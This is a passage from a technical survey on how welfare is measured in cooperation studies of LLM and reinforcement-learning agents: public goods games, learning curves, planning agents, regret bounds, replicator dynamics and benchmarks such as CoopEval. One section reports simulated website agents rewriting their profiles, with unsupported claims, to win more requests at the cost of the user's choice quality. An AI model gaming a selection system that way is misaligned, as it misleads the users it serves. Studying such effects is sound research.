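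The table also shows that contributions and welfare can rank groups differently. Llama's agents contributed 5 tokens more than GPT-4o's on average, but earned slightly less. If everyone is in the same group and contributes $c$ tokens, the mean payoff before punishment is $40 + 0.6c$, because rewards only move tokens from one agent to another. This gives 51.2 for Llama and 48.2 for GPT-4o, but the actual payoffs were 46.8 and 48.1, so Llama's groups lost more than 4 tokens per agent per round. Each punishment token destroys 4 tokens, so about one punishment token per agent per round would account for this loss.

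The difference in payoff between the two models is small, and Llama's payoffs varied a lot over its five runs. Still, an evaluator who looked only at contributions would miss the payoff lost to sanctions. The study mainly found that models built for step-by-step reasoning, such as o1-mini, cooperated less than the other models. All the models it tested date from early 2025 or before, and o1-preview and the high-effort version of o3-mini were each run only once.

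### Agents that always contribute

An operator can add agents that always cooperate as an alternative to punishing free-riders. *Social Catalysts, Not Moral Agents* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested this in groups of ten. Zero, one or two members of each group were "anchoring agents", simple programs that contributed all their wealth in every round. The other members ran on GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash or DeepSeek-V3. Half of the groups knew that the game would last ten rounds, and the researchers told the others that it would continue indefinitely.

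Without anchors, agents initially contributed about 55% of their wealth, and this share typically declined over time. In the regression's baseline case, with DeepSeek-V3 as the reference model, it fell by 3.1 percentage points per round. With one anchor the share barely fell, and with two it rose slightly.

| Anchors in a group of ten | Change in contribution share per round |
|---|---|
| None | −3.1 points |
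| One | −0.2 points |
| Two | +1.2 points |

These figures leave out the anchors' own contributions, so the change came from the other agents. Showing everyone's individual contributions, instead of just the group average, had about the same effect as adding one anchor. Without anchors, GPT-4.1 contributed the most at the start but its contributions fell the fastest, while Gemini was the most likely to contribute more as the game went on.

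Hu and colleagues were right to track contribution shares here, because wealth would have been a poor measure of changes in cooperation. The agents carried their wealth over from round to round, and the game tripled whatever they contributed, so a group that contributes a share $c$ of its wealth multiplies its total wealth by $1 + 2c$. A group that starts with 100 tokens ends with 300 whether it contributes everything in the first round and nothing in the second, or the reverse. Final wealth is the starting wealth multiplied by the growth factor for each round, so it doesn't depend on whether cooperation was rising or falling. Average wealth over the two rounds does depend on this, but it is higher for the group whose cooperation collapsed (300 tokens) than for the group whose cooperation rose (200).

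After the tenth round, the researchers withdrew the anchors. They told each agent that it would play a single round with nine strangers, gave it 10 tokens and removed the record of earlier contributions. The agent kept only its last summary of its beliefs. On average, agents that had played with anchors did not contribute more than the others by a statistically significant amount. The choice of model mattered more. Gemini remained generous, DeepSeek contributed about 4 tokens and GPT-4.1 contributed very little, except after games with two anchors and public contributions, when it gave more.

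Hu and colleagues conclude that the anchors made the agents comply but did not lead them to adopt a cooperative norm. The test is good evidence that the effect doesn't carry over to a completely new situation. It is weaker evidence about what happens when an operator only removes the anchors, because the final round also changed the other players, erased most of the history and left no future rounds in which cooperation could be rewarded. Any of these changes could make an agent contribute less.

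A cleaner test would remove only the anchors and let the same agents continue for several more rounds. Comparing final welfare before and after the removal would show how much of their cooperation the agents could maintain without support.

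## Agents that learn during the evaluation

The language models in the fishing and public goods games reacted to one another, but their training had already ended. In many other studies, the agents learn during the evaluation, usually by reinforcement learning, in which an agent tries actions and becomes more likely to repeat those that earn rewards. Time in these studies means training time, and researchers call a plot of welfare against it a learning curve.

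### Reading a learning curve

Suppose three methods each train a pair of agents for 1,000 episodes on the Prisoner's Dilemma from the first section, where a pair earns 2 points if both defect and 4 if both cooperate. The slow method raises welfare steadily from 2 to 4 over the 1,000 episodes. The fast method reaches 4 in 200 episodes and stays there. The unstable method also reaches 4 in 200 episodes, but drops to 2 at episode 400 and returns to 4 at episode 800.

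| Method | Average welfare | Final welfare | Largest fall from an earlier peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 3.0 | 4 | 0 |
| Fast | 3.8 | 4 | 0 |
| Unstable | 3.0 | 4 | 2 |

All three methods tie on final welfare. The average distinguishes the fast method but gives the other two the same score, because it combines the speed of learning with its stability. An evaluator who cares about stability should also report the largest fall in welfare. A fall matters even if the agents recover, since a developer who had stopped the unstable method at episode 500 would have ended up with two defectors.

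Machine learning researchers often report the area under the learning curve. When the curve plots social welfare, dividing that area by the length of training gives the normalised area, which equals average welfare. Evaluators often measure welfare only every few steps and estimate the values in between, so a collapse that begins and ends between two measurements doesn't affect the area.

### Welfare in training and welfare in tests

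Exploration affects welfare during training but can be switched off afterwards. Suppose two agents have learned to cooperate, but each still picks a move at random in 20% of rounds. Half of those random moves are defections, so each agent cooperates 90% of the time and the pair earns an average of 3.8 points per round. If the evaluator switches off learning and exploration and tests the same agents, the pair earns 4 points per round.

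Exploration can also make a group look better than it is. Two agents that have learned to defect but explore at the same rate cooperate 10% of the time in training and earn 2.2 points, compared with 2 in a test. The gap between the cooperators and the defectors is therefore 1.6 points in training and 2 in the test.

The difference can be much larger in big groups. If a task succeeds only when every agent does its part, and each agent explores by doing something else 5% of the time, five agents succeed in 77% of episodes and ten agents in 60%. Without exploration, both groups would succeed every time. An evaluator who compared the ends of their training curves might wrongly conclude that the larger group had learned less.

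A learning curve can show either what the agents earned while they learned, including during exploration, or how well a frozen copy of them performed when training was paused at regular intervals for testing. The average of the first curve is the right measure of how much welfare was lost during learning, which matters if, for example, the agents learn while serving customers. The average of the second measures how early in training the developer had good agents available.

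### Eleven training methods, two rankings

*More Methods, Better Agents?* (Zhong, Fang and colleagues, October 2026) shows how far the average and the end of a learning curve can diverge. It compares eleven methods of training language models on four benchmarks: household chores in a text world, science experiments, questions that require a search engine, and online shopping. With models of three sizes, there were twelve settings and 132 training runs, each lasting 100 steps with a test every five steps. The tasks are for a single agent and the scores measure task success, not group welfare, but averages and endpoints are calculated the same way for any learning curve.

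The baseline method, GRPO, rewards the model only for the outcome of a task. The other ten methods add self-distillation, in which a copy of the model sees extra information during training and acts as a teacher. The table shows scores for four of the methods, averaged over the twelve settings.

| Method | Final score | Average over training |
|---|---|---|
| PCSD | 54.26 | 38.45 |
| AgentOPSD | 51.34 | 34.41 |
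| GRPO | 49.68 | 36.89 |
| OCSD | 49.50 | 39.88 |

OCSD ranks first of the eleven methods on the average score but fourth on the final score. AgentOPSD ranks second on the final score but ninth on the average score, below the baseline.

One of AgentOPSD's runs looks much like the unstable method above. On the household tasks with the medium-sized model, its success rate reached 60.0% at step 35, stayed at or below 4.3% in all six tests from step 45 to step 70, and climbed to 79.3% by step 100. Another method, GRPO+OPSD, also collapsed in this setting, from 39.3% at step 20 to zero at step 25, but it finished at 2.1%. Both collapses were severe, but only GRPO+OPSD's is visible in the final score, because AgentOPSD recovered.

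Other runs declined late, and nine of the 132 finished at least 20 points below their best test result. OCSD reached 85.0% on the household tasks at step 60 but ended at 51.4%. Its last three tests averaged 50.5%, so the low final score wasn't due to one unlucky measurement. This decline helps explain how a method can have the highest average score but not the highest final score.

The ranking by final performance also depends on whether the evaluator compares methods after the same number of training steps or the same amount of time. Most of the added methods take longer per step than GRPO because the teacher requires extra computation. On the household tasks, AgentOPSD's average success rate across the three model sizes was 68.10% after 100 steps, compared with 58.10% for GRPO. But in the time GRPO took to complete its 100 steps, AgentOPSD reached only 37.63%, which is the more relevant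 figure for a developer who pays by the hour.

Zhong and colleagues trained each method only once in each setting. They repeated the final tests eight times, which reduces the noise from testing but doesn't show whether a second training run would collapse in the same way. The results are therefore good evidence that the two rankings can differ, but weaker evidence about which method is more stable.

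### A planning agent that is switched off

Training can produce cooperation that depends on outside support, and a high final score doesn't show whether that support is still needed. Baumann, Graepel and Shawe-Taylor tested this in *Adaptive Mechanism Design* (2018) with two learners and a planning agent. The planning agent watches the learners' moves and gives them extra rewards or punishments of up to 3 points. It chooses these by predicting how they will change the learners' next update and whether that change will raise the sum of the learners' original payoffs.

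The learners played three games, each with a different reason to defect. The table gives the payoff to one player.

| | Both cooperate | Cooperates alone | Defects alone | Both defect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 3 | 0 | 4 | 1 |
| Chicken | 3 | 2 | 3.5 | 1 |
| Stag Hunt | 3 | 0 | 2 | 1 |

Each learner began by cooperating 25% of the time and played 4,000 episodes, with or without the planning agent. The researchers then switched the planning agent off and let the learners that had played with it continue for another 4,000 episodes. The results below were measured at the end of each stage and averaged over ten runs. Welfare is the sum of the two players' payoffs, excluding the planning agent's additions, so its maximum is 6.

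| | Prisoner's Dilemma | Chicken | Stag Hunt |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Mutual cooperation** | | | |
| Without the planning agent | 0.004% | 3.7% | 0.004% |
| With the planning agent | 98.7% | 99.0% | 99.1% |
| 4,000 episodes after switching it off | 0.48% | 53.8% | 99.6% |
| **Welfare** | | | |
| Without the planning agent | 2.024 | 5.44 | 2.00 |
| With the planning agent | 5.975 | 5.995 | 5.964 |
| 4,000 episodes after switching it off | 2.60 | 5.728 | 5.986 |

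While the planning agent is on, the results are almost the same across the games. Once it is turned off, cooperation almost disappears in the Prisoner's Dilemma, partly survives in Chicken and continues in Stag Hunt.

The payoffs explain the difference. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, defecting earns a player 1 point more whatever the other does, so learners drift back to it as soon as the support ends. In Stag Hunt, a player whose partner cooperates with probability $q$ expects $3q$ from cooperating and $2q + (1-q) = 1 + q$ from defecting, so cooperating is better whenever $q$ is above 1/2. The learners started below this threshold, at 25%, and without help they moved towards defection. The planning agent raised them above it, and from then on their own payoffs kept them cooperating.

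In Chicken, cooperating is the better choice only when $q$ is below 2/3. If both players cooperate, either can gain by defecting, but once one defects reliably, the other does best to keep cooperating. Welfare is a poor measure of cooperation in this game because the players still earn 5.5 points together when only one defects. After the planning agent was turned off, mutual cooperation fell by almost half, while welfare fell by less than 5%.

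Baumann and colleagues calculated these values from the learners' final probabilities of cooperating. Testing only each learner's most likely move could give a different result. For example, if both players in Chicken cooperate with probability 2/3, their expected welfare is 5.33. Their most likely move is to cooperate, so a test without the randomness would give a welfare of 6 and make them look as if they always cooperate. Researchers should therefore report whether their tests keep the agents' randomness.

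### The persistence test

Baumann and colleagues' procedure works for any form of support, including the always-cooperating agents in the previous section. The evaluator trains one group with the support until its welfare has settled, then removes the support, changes nothing else, and lets the agents go on learning. A control group learns for the same total time without ever having the support. The share of the benefit that persists is

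$$\frac{W_{\text{after}} - W_{\text{never}}}{W_{\text{with}} - W_{\text{never}}},$$

where $W_{\text{with}}$ is final welfare with the support, $W_{\text{after}}$ is final welfare some time after its removal, and $W_{\text{never}}$ is the control group's final welfare. The published figures give 15% for the Prisoner's Dilemma, 52% for Chicken and 101% for Stag Hunt. (The control groups in the 2018 study learned for 4,000 episodes, not 8,000, so these values are approximate.) The value for Chicken is also the least certain, because the support raised welfare there by only 0.56 points and the results after its removal varied widely between runs.

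If agents will keep learning after release, the test must let them keep learning after the support ends. If the researchers had frozen the learners in the Prisoner's Dilemma before switching off the planning agent, mutual cooperation would have stayed at 98.7% however long the test ran. That result would be little evidence of how the agents would behave once they resumed learning. A frozen test is fine for agents that won't learn after release.

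The test must also last long enough. These learners adjust a single number, $\theta$, and cooperate with probability $p = e^\theta/(1+e^\theta)$. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, learning lowers $\theta$ at a rate proportional to $p(1-p)$, which is 0.25 when $p$ is 50% but only about 0.01 when $p$ is 99%. A learner that follows this rule exactly takes about eight times as long to fall from 99% to 50% as from 90% to 50%. An agent that almost always cooperates rarely tries defecting, so it is slow to discover that defection now earns more. In a short test, this delay could look like lasting cooperation.

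The Prisoner's Dilemma result may partly reflect this delay. Each cooperator adds 2 points to the pair's total in this version of the game, so a welfare of 2.60 means an average of 0.3 cooperators per round. Mutual cooperation had fallen to 0.48%, so in roughly 29% of rounds one player cooperated while the other defected. More training would probably have eliminated most of this one-sided cooperation. Plotting welfare after the removal is better than reporting a single later value.

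The planning agent's payments are an even less reliable guide to whether it is still necessary. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, they averaged 0.77 points per round but fell towards zero by the end of training. The planning agent rewarded cooperation at first, then switched to punishing defection once cooperation was common. By then hardly anyone defected, so it rarely had to punish. The threat of punishment was enough to sustain cooperation, which collapsed without the planning agent. An evaluator who saw only the final payments might wrongly conclude that the planning agent was no longer needed.

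Averages over several runs can hide failures too. In one variant, where the planning agent could only transfer rewards between the two players, mutual cooperation in Stag Hunt averaged 69.2% over ten runs, with a standard deviation of 45.3 percentage points. Seven runs at 98.9% and three at zero would give the same mean and standard deviation, so there may have been no run close to 69%.

The planning agent also worked much less well in a richer environment. *Cooperative Artificial Intelligence* (Baumann, 2022) tested it on the Coin Game, in which two agents on a small grid collect red and blue coins. An agent earns 1 point for any coin, but taking a coin of the other agent's colour costs that agent 2 points, so two agents that take every coin they can earn nothing on average. Over 250,000 episodes, welfare rose somewhat above zero, but the amount varied widely across the five runs, and in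 one run a learner ended up well below zero. Learning took more than 100,000 episodes and never produced consistent mutual cooperation. Because the results were so unstable, there was little cooperation to test for persistence.

### How studies of learning agents report welfare

The 2018 study tabulates welfare only at the end of each stage. The thesis plots whole learning curves, smoothed over the latest 100 episodes. *SocialJax*, the suite of environments from the first section, plots learning curves and also tabulates mean returns, although the main text doesn't state which part of training the tabulated values cover. The curves show details missing from the tables, for example that one method with a centralised view of all agents trained less stably than the others.

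*SocialJax* also tests agents whose policies are frozen after training. The researchers trained cooperators by giving all agents a common reward and defectors by giving each its own reward, then mixed the two types in different proportions and averaged their rewards over 30 episodes. In the open version of the apple-harvesting game, a single defector severely reduced the other agents' returns. The cooperators had learned to leave apples to regrow, and the defector took them. High final welfare in training therefore depends on both an agent's policy and the partners it trained with, and it can change drastically with new partners.

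In studies of contracts and incentives, the evaluator must also choose whether to count transferred or added rewards as welfare. Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Get It in Writing*, let agents propose binding contracts that transfer reward from one agent to another. In one version of the Prisoner's Dilemma, a defector must transfer 1.5 points to the other player, which makes cooperating the better choice for both. These transfers cancel out of the sum because one agent gains what the other loses. The planning agent's rewards come from outside the group, so they would add to the sum if counted, even though someone has to provide them.

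The contract study also weights time both within episodes and across training. Christoffersen and colleagues define welfare as the sum of the agents' discounted rewards from the start of the game, so early rewards count most within an episode. But they compare methods after a fixed amount of training, either 1 million or 10 million environment steps, so the comparison reflects how the agents perform at the end of training.

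*Principal-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Ivanov, Dütting and colleagues, 2024) separates training from testing more strictly. It trains a principal, an outside party that pays agents according to observable results, with access to the agents' learning problem. It then tests the principal on agents whose workings the principal can't see. This is closer to how such a system would be used, because a marketplace operator seldom controls how its customers train their agents. The payments continue throughout, so this test measures something different from the persistence test.

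A reported endpoint can actually be an average. Guo, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Welfare-Enhancing Mechanism Design for Agent Ecosystems*, simulated 60 days of a market in which a user's agent decides which of 100 websites to ask for documents, based on short profiles that the websites' own agents write. Ten of the websites' agents kept rewriting their profiles to win more requests. They learned from the growing record of their own results, without any retraining of the underlying language model.

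The rewriting gave these ten websites about 49% more exposure, while the quality of the user's choices fell. The researchers then gave the platform a way to favour websites whose documents had proved useful before. They report that this policy "ends at a Welfare Gain of +2.01 points". Welfare Gain combines the quality of the user's choices with the websites' exposure. Readers can use their table to check which period the +2.01 figure covers.

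| Averages over 60 days | Quality of choices | Exposure |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed profiles | 51.91 | 5.11 |
| Rewritten profiles | 50.66 | 7.60 |
| Rewritten profiles with the platform's policy | 52.80 | 7.34 |

Rewriting cost 1.25 points of quality and gained 2.49 points of exposure, so the formula values a point of exposure at $1.25/2.49$, or about 0.50 points of quality. The policy's gain over rewriting alone is then

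$$(52.80 - 50.66) + 0.50 \times (7.34 - 7.60) \approx 2.01.$$

The reported gain is thus the last value of a running average, which covers all 60 days, including the unstable first third. The gain in the final days could be larger or smaller. Guo and colleagues do report some true endpoint values, such as a 43.8% smaller share of unsupported claims in the profiles, but those measure something else. A "final" value on a cumulative plot may cover only the latest period or everything so far, so it is worth checking what the vertical axis shows.

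### Regret and average welfare

Theorists can sometimes guarantee how well a group of learners will do, but most of these guarantees concern the average. They rely on regret, the amount an agent lost by not playing the best single action throughout, judged with hindsight. If $a_t$ is the list of all agents' actions in period $t$ and $a_{-i,t}$ is the same list without agent $i$, then agent $i$'s regret after $T$ periods is

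$$\mathrm{Reg}_i = \max_{a}\sum_{t=1}^{T} u_i(a, a_{-i,t}) - \sum_{t=1}^{T} u_i(a_t),$$

where $u_i$ is the agent's payoff. A learning rule has low regret if $\mathrm{Reg}_i/T$ shrinks to zero as the run gets longer.

Regret holds the other agents' past actions fixed, which matters in social dilemmas because it ignores how a partner would have reacted to a different action. Two agents that always cooperate in the first section's Prisoner's Dilemma each have a regret of 1 point per round, because defecting against the same cooperative moves would have earned 3 points instead of 2. Two agents that always defect have no regret.

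Low regret still guarantees some welfare in what Tim Roughgarden called smooth games. Write $\mathrm{SW}(a)$ for the sum of payoffs when the agents play $a$. A game is smooth with parameters $\lambda$ and $\mu$ if, for any two lists of actions $a$ and $a^*$,

$$\sum_i u_i(a^*_i, a_{-i}) \ge \lambda\,\mathrm{SW}(a^*) - \mu\,\mathrm{SW}(a).$$

The left side adds up what each agent would get if it alone switched to its part of $a^*$. The condition limits how much the other agents' behaviour can reduce that total.

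The guarantee follows in a few lines. Let $a^*$ be the actions with the highest possible welfare, $\mathrm{OPT}$. By the definition of regret, agent $i$ earned at least what it would have earned by always playing $a^*_i$, minus $\mathrm{Reg}_i$. Adding this up over all agents and periods and applying the smoothness condition gives

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathrm{SW}(a_t) \ge \sum_{t=1}^{T}\bigl(\lambda\,\mathrm{OPT} - \mu\,\mathrm{SW}(a_t)\bigr) - \sum_i \mathrm{Reg}_i.$$

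Moving the $\mu$ terms to the left and dividing by $T(1+\mu)$ gives

$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathrm{SW}(a_t) \ge \frac{\lambda}{1+\mu}\,\mathrm{OPT} - \frac{1}{(1+\mu)T}\sum_i \mathrm{Reg}_i.$$

If regret is low, the last term approaches zero over a long run, so average welfare is at least about $\lambda/(1+\mu)$ of the best possible. The largest such fraction for a game is its robust price of anarchy.

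For the Prisoner's Dilemma, the fraction is one half. Setting $\mu = 2\lambda$ satisfies the condition for every pair of outcomes, and $\lambda/(1+2\lambda)$ approaches 1/2 as $\lambda$ grows. Half of the best possible 4 points is 2, which is what two defectors earn, so the theorem gives no reason to expect cooperation.

Low regret doesn't guarantee high welfare in the last period either. Suppose two agents each earn 1 point if they choose the same action and nothing otherwise. They both choose A in every period except the last, when one of them switches to B. That agent's regret is 1 point over the whole run and the other's is zero. If the run is long, regret per period is tiny and average welfare is almost 2, but final welfare is 0.

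### Strategies that never settle

The same coordination game shows why theorists must also distinguish average welfare from the welfare of average strategies. Suppose both agents choose A in odd periods and B in even ones. They always match, so average welfare is 2. Each agent's average strategy is to choose A or B with probability 1/2. If the agents played these average strategies independently, they would match with probability 1/2, and expected welfare would be 1.

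Now suppose one agent chooses A while the other chooses B, and they swap every period. Each still chooses A half of the time, but they never match, so their welfare is 0. The same average strategies can therefore produce an average welfare of 0, 1 or 2.

The alternating pair that always matches has negative regret. Each agent earned 1 point per period, but would have earned only half a point by sticking to either action against its partner's actual choices. The welfare guarantee subtracts regret, so negative regret raises the guaranteed average.

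Anagnostides, Panageas and colleagues (2022), in *On Last-Iterate Convergence Beyond Zero-Sum Games*, use this fact in a theorem about a family of learning rules called optimistic mirror descent. An agent following such a rule shifts its probabilities gradually towards actions that pay well, and assumes that the next period's payoffs will resemble the latest ones. The theorem concerns Nash equilibria, which are combinations of strategies where no agent can gain by changing its own strategy alone. If all the agents use a suitable version of the rule for long enough, at least one of two things happens:

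- At some point in the run, the agents come close to a Nash equilibrium.
- Their average welfare satisfies

$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathrm{SW}(x_t) \ge \frac{\lambda}{1+\mu}\,\mathrm{OPT} + \frac{1}{1+\mu}\cdot\frac{\gamma^2}{16\eta}.$$

Here $x_t$ is the list of the agents' strategies in period $t$, $\eta$ is the size of their learning steps, and $\gamma$ sets the threshold for being near an equilibrium. Agents that never come near an equilibrium must keep changing their strategies. For these learning rules, a known bound on regret falls as the strategies change more, so the sum of the agents' regrets eventually becomes negative and average welfare exceeds the usual guarantee.

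The theorem is elegant, but evaluators should interpret it narrowly. When $\gamma$ and $\eta$ are both 0.1, the extra welfare is at most 0.006 on a scale where each agent's payoff lies between −1 and 1. The agents may also be near equilibrium in one period and move away from it later. Finally, an equilibrium can be a bad outcome, as in the Prisoner's Dilemma, where the only equilibrium is mutual defection.

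Other theorems, called last-iterate results, do concern the end of learning. An iterate is the strategy an agent has at one step. Many of these results cover two-player zero-sum games, such as two-player poker, in which one player's gain is the other's loss, so average and final welfare are always zero. Anagnostides and colleagues extend the theory to potential games, in which a single function tracks every agent's gain from changing its action. They prove that ordinary mirror descent with suitable settings reaches an approximate equilibrium, where no agent could gain more than $\varepsilon$ by switching, in a number of steps proportional to $1/\varepsilon^2$. The Prisoner's Dilemma is a potential game, with the number of defectors as the function, so the theorem predicts that two learners of this kind will come close to mutual defection at some point.

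The same paper proves that in some games, learners using a related rule, optimistic gradient descent, always converge to an equilibrium with zero welfare, although another equilibrium has a welfare of at least $2R^2$. Here $R$ is a limit on the size of the players' strategies, and it can be arbitrarily large. So a flat learning curve, which is evidence that the agents have stopped changing, isn't evidence that they've found a good way to cooperate.

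### The price of a better final choice

The bandit theorem from the third section, by Bubeck, Munos and Stoltz, limits how far a single learner can both lose few points while learning and choose reliably at the end. For example, suppose a learner has 1,000 plays on two slot machines, one of which gives 1 point with probability 0.6 and the other with probability 0.5. Each play of the worse machine earns 0.1 points less on average than a play of the better one. At the end, the learner recommends the machine with the better record.

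| Plays of the worse machine | Cumulative regret | Chance of recommending the worse machine | Simple regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 2.9% | 0.0029 |
| 500 | 50 | 0.07% | 0.00007 |

The learner that plays the worse machine only 100 times loses less while learning (cumulative regret). But it has less evidence about that machine, so someone who follows its recommendation loses more per play on average (simple regret). Its total loss stays lower until someone has followed the recommendation for about 14,000 plays, so for most purposes it is the better learner here.

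A group of learning agents faces the same trade-off, but each agent's evidence about its partners goes out of date as they learn, whereas evidence about the machines stays valid because their odds are fixed. The partners' exploration also adds noise to everything the agent observes. Extra exploration may therefore improve final welfare less than the bandit calculation suggests, or not at all if the partners have changed by the time the agent acts on what it learned.

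## Populations in which successful agents spread

Selection changes a group's welfare by changing its mix of agents, for example when users switch from assistants that earn them little to ones that earn more. Time here is counted in generations.

### The replicator rule

The standard model is replicator dynamics. Let $x_i$ be the share of type $i$ in the population, $f_i$ its average payoff against that population, and $\bar f$ the average payoff of everyone. The share of type $i$ in the next generation is

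$$x_i' = x_i\,\frac{f_i}{\bar f}.$$

A type that earns 10% more than the average therefore grows by 10%.

In this example, agents play the Prisoner's Dilemma from the first section, and each one either always cooperates or always defects. If a share $x$ cooperates and the agents meet at random, a cooperator earns $2x$ on average, a defector earns $1 + 2x$, and the mean payoff is $1 + x$. The table starts with $x = 1/2$.

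| Generation | Share of cooperators | Cooperator's payoff | Defector's payoff | Mean payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 1.00 | 2.00 | 1.50 |
| 2 | 33.3% | 0.67 | 1.67 | 1.33 |
| 3 | 16.7% | 0.33 | 1.33 | 1.17 |
| 4 | 4.8% | 0.10 | 1.10 | 1.05 |

Defectors always earn 1 point more than cooperators, so they keep spreading and the mean payoff tends to 1. The defectors' payoff falls too, because there are fewer cooperators to exploit.

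Average welfare over the generations exceeds final welfare by an amount that depends on the speed of selection. A common variant of the rule multiplies each share by $e^{\eta f_i}$, where $\eta$ is a learning rate, and then rescales the shares so that they add up to 1. With $\eta = 0.1$, cooperators disappear much more slowly than under the original rule. Over the first 20 generations, the mean payoff averages 1.29 under the variant and 1.05 under the original, although it approaches 1 under both. Unless a researcher can say how many weeks or months a generation lasts, an average over generations mostly reflects the chosen speed.

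Selection can also raise welfare. Suppose each pair now plays repeatedly, with an 80% chance of another round after each one, and the cooperators are retaliators, who cooperate first and then copy their partner's last move. If each round counts in proportion to its chance of being reached, two retaliators each earn 2 points per round and two defectors each earn 1. When a retaliator meets a defector, the retaliator earns 0.8 and the defector earns 1.4. If retaliators make up a share $x$ of the population, they earn $0.8 + 1.2x$ on average and defectors earn $1 + 0.4x$, so retaliators do better whenever $x$ is more than a quarter.

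If the population starts evenly split, the mean payoff starts at 1.30 and rises towards 2. If retaliators start at 20%, it starts at 1.07 and falls towards 1. The rules and types are the same in both cases, so the final value depends on the starting mix as well as the game.

### CoopEval's two scores

*CoopEval* applies this kind of selection to six language models: Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B, and two versions of Gemini 3 Flash, with and without step-by-step reasoning. The researchers told each model to maximise its own points in four social dilemmas: the Prisoner's Dilemma with the payoffs used above, a three-player public goods game, a trust game about investing and sharing the returns, and the Traveler's Dilemma, in which two sellers gain by undercutting each other's price.

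The models played each game without any support and then with mechanisms of four kinds:

- **Repetition.** The same agents meet again with a probability of 80% and see what happened in the last three rounds.
- **Reputation.** Agents get new partners every round and see their partners' records. A fuller version also shows the records of those partners' earlier partners.
- **Mediation.** An agent can let a mediator with a published plan choose its move. For example, the mediator might cooperate if both agents delegate and defect on behalf of an agent that delegates alone. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, delegating to this mediator never earns less than defecting.
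- **Contracts.** Agents agree on payments to one another that depend on their moves.

Under mediation and contracts, each agent proposes a plan and the group votes on which to use. The paper proves that repetition, the fuller version of reputation, mediation and contracts can all sustain cooperation among rational agents. For repetition and this version of reputation, the proof assumes that future rounds are likely enough.

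The benchmark's "Mean" score is a model's average payoff when it meets every combination of the six models equally often. For "Fitness", the researchers start from an even mix, run 1,000 steps of the slower replicator rule above with $\eta = 0.1$, and calculate each model's payoff against the final population. The group values below weight the models by population share, on a scale where 0 is full defection and 1 is full cooperation.

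| Mechanism | Mean (even mix) | Fitness (after selection) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.072 | 0.021 |
| Reputation, fuller version | 0.227 | not available |
| Reputation, simple version | 0.321 | not available |
| Repetition | 0.587 | 0.992 |
| Mediation | 0.695 | 1.000 |
| Contracts | 0.801 | 0.999 |

Contracts have the highest score in the even mix, 0.214 above repetition, but that lead falls to 0.007 after selection. The first column matters to an operator of an open platform who can't choose which models customers use. If customers can see what each model earns and switch freely, the second column matters more.

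Contracts also lead mediation by less than the first column suggests, because almost all of the lead comes from one game. In the public goods game, the rescaled payoffs are 0.88 with contracts and 0.47 with mediation. Over the other three games, the averages are 0.78 and 0.77. *CoopEval* attributes part of the difference to GPT-4o and Qwen, which often failed to delegate to the mediator the group had chosen. Once selection has removed these models, their mistakes no longer lower the score.

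### Better partners or fewer weak models

"Mean" is an average over the initial mix of models, so it measures welfare in the first generation rather than average welfare over time. "Fitness" does correspond to final welfare. The benchmark doesn't report an average of the generations in between.

Within each match, the repetition scores give earlier rounds more weight. The researchers ran 15 rounds and gave each round 0.8 times the weight of the one before, to match the 80% chance of continuing that they had told the models about. The first three rounds therefore make up about half of the score and the last round less than 1%. The researchers argue that an unweighted average would score a different game from the one described to the models.

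"Fitness" is higher than "Mean" because each model meets different partners after selection and because models that earn little now carry little weight in the average. The published scores are enough to separate these effects. If all six models played against the final population but still counted equally, their average would be 0.79 with repetition or contracts and 0.78 with mediation.

With repetition, the change of partners accounts for half of the improvement, from 0.59 to 0.79, and the change in weights for the other half. With contracts, the change of partners contributes nothing, because the equally weighted average is 0.80 before selection and 0.79 after it. The increase to 0.999 comes entirely from counting only the models that do well. GPT-4o scores only 0.37 against the final population with contracts and 0.25 with mediation, so a customer who kept using it would see little of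 the near-perfect cooperation reflected in the group score.

Some of the winners were also better off before selection. A high payoff in a mixed population may depend on partners that selection will remove. Gemini without reasoning scored 1.138 with contracts in the even mix, above the score for full cooperation, because some of its partners agreed to contracts or made moves that favoured it. After selection it scored 0.999. In one example from the public goods game with contracts, Qwen's payoff fell from second-highest in the even mix to second-lowest at the end.

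"Fitness" also involves no new games. The researchers measured every combination three times and then recalculated the averages as the shares changed, so the models had no chance to respond to the changing population. The calculation always began with an even mix. Universal defection remains an equilibrium under every mechanism, so a population that started with more defectors might have ended up with only defectors. Repeating the calculation from many starting mixes would test this without further calls to the models.

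The missing scores for reputation are a bigger gap. An agent's payoff under reputation depends on a pool of changing partners and their histories, so the researchers had no table of separate match-ups to reweight. Reputation may not stay in last place after selection, and selection may not favour the same models. Gemini without reasoning had the highest "Mean" score with repetition but the lowest with both versions of reputation, where Qwen scored highest.

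Tewolde, the benchmark's lead researcher, warns in *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure* that the results compare specific implementations, not whole families of mechanisms. Reputation may have done badly because the agents had no way to agree on what counted as good behaviour, while mediation and contracts included a vote.

### Hundreds of agents

Other researchers have let language models' strategies play new games in every generation. In *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026) asked Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini to describe strategies in words and then write them as code. Half of the prompts asked for a selfish strategy and half for a collective one, using several synonyms for each. This produced 9,216 strategies that could play thousands of games without further calls to the models.

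The simulated population consists of 512 users, each with a model and an attitude, selfish or collective. In every generation, the users' agents play at least four games of 20 rounds in random groups. Each user $i$ then looks at one other user $j$ and copies that user's model and attitude with probability

$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\pi_j - \pi_i)}},$$

where $\pi$ is a user's total payoff on a scale from 0 to 1. Users with equal payoffs copy each other half of the time, and even the largest possible gap raises this only to 73%, so selection is gradual. Random changes occasionally bring back models and attitudes that have died out. Willis and colleagues ran the process for 2,000 generations, 100 times for each game and group size, and averaged the results over the last 100 generations.

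There are three games. The public goods game doubles all contributions and shares them equally. In the collective risk game, everyone receives a benefit if at least half of the group contributes. In the third game, agents harvest a shared resource. Welfare runs from 0% for the lowest possible total to 100% for the highest.

| | Public goods | Collective risk | Shared resource |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Groups of 4** | | | |
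| Final welfare | 65% | 57% | 91% |
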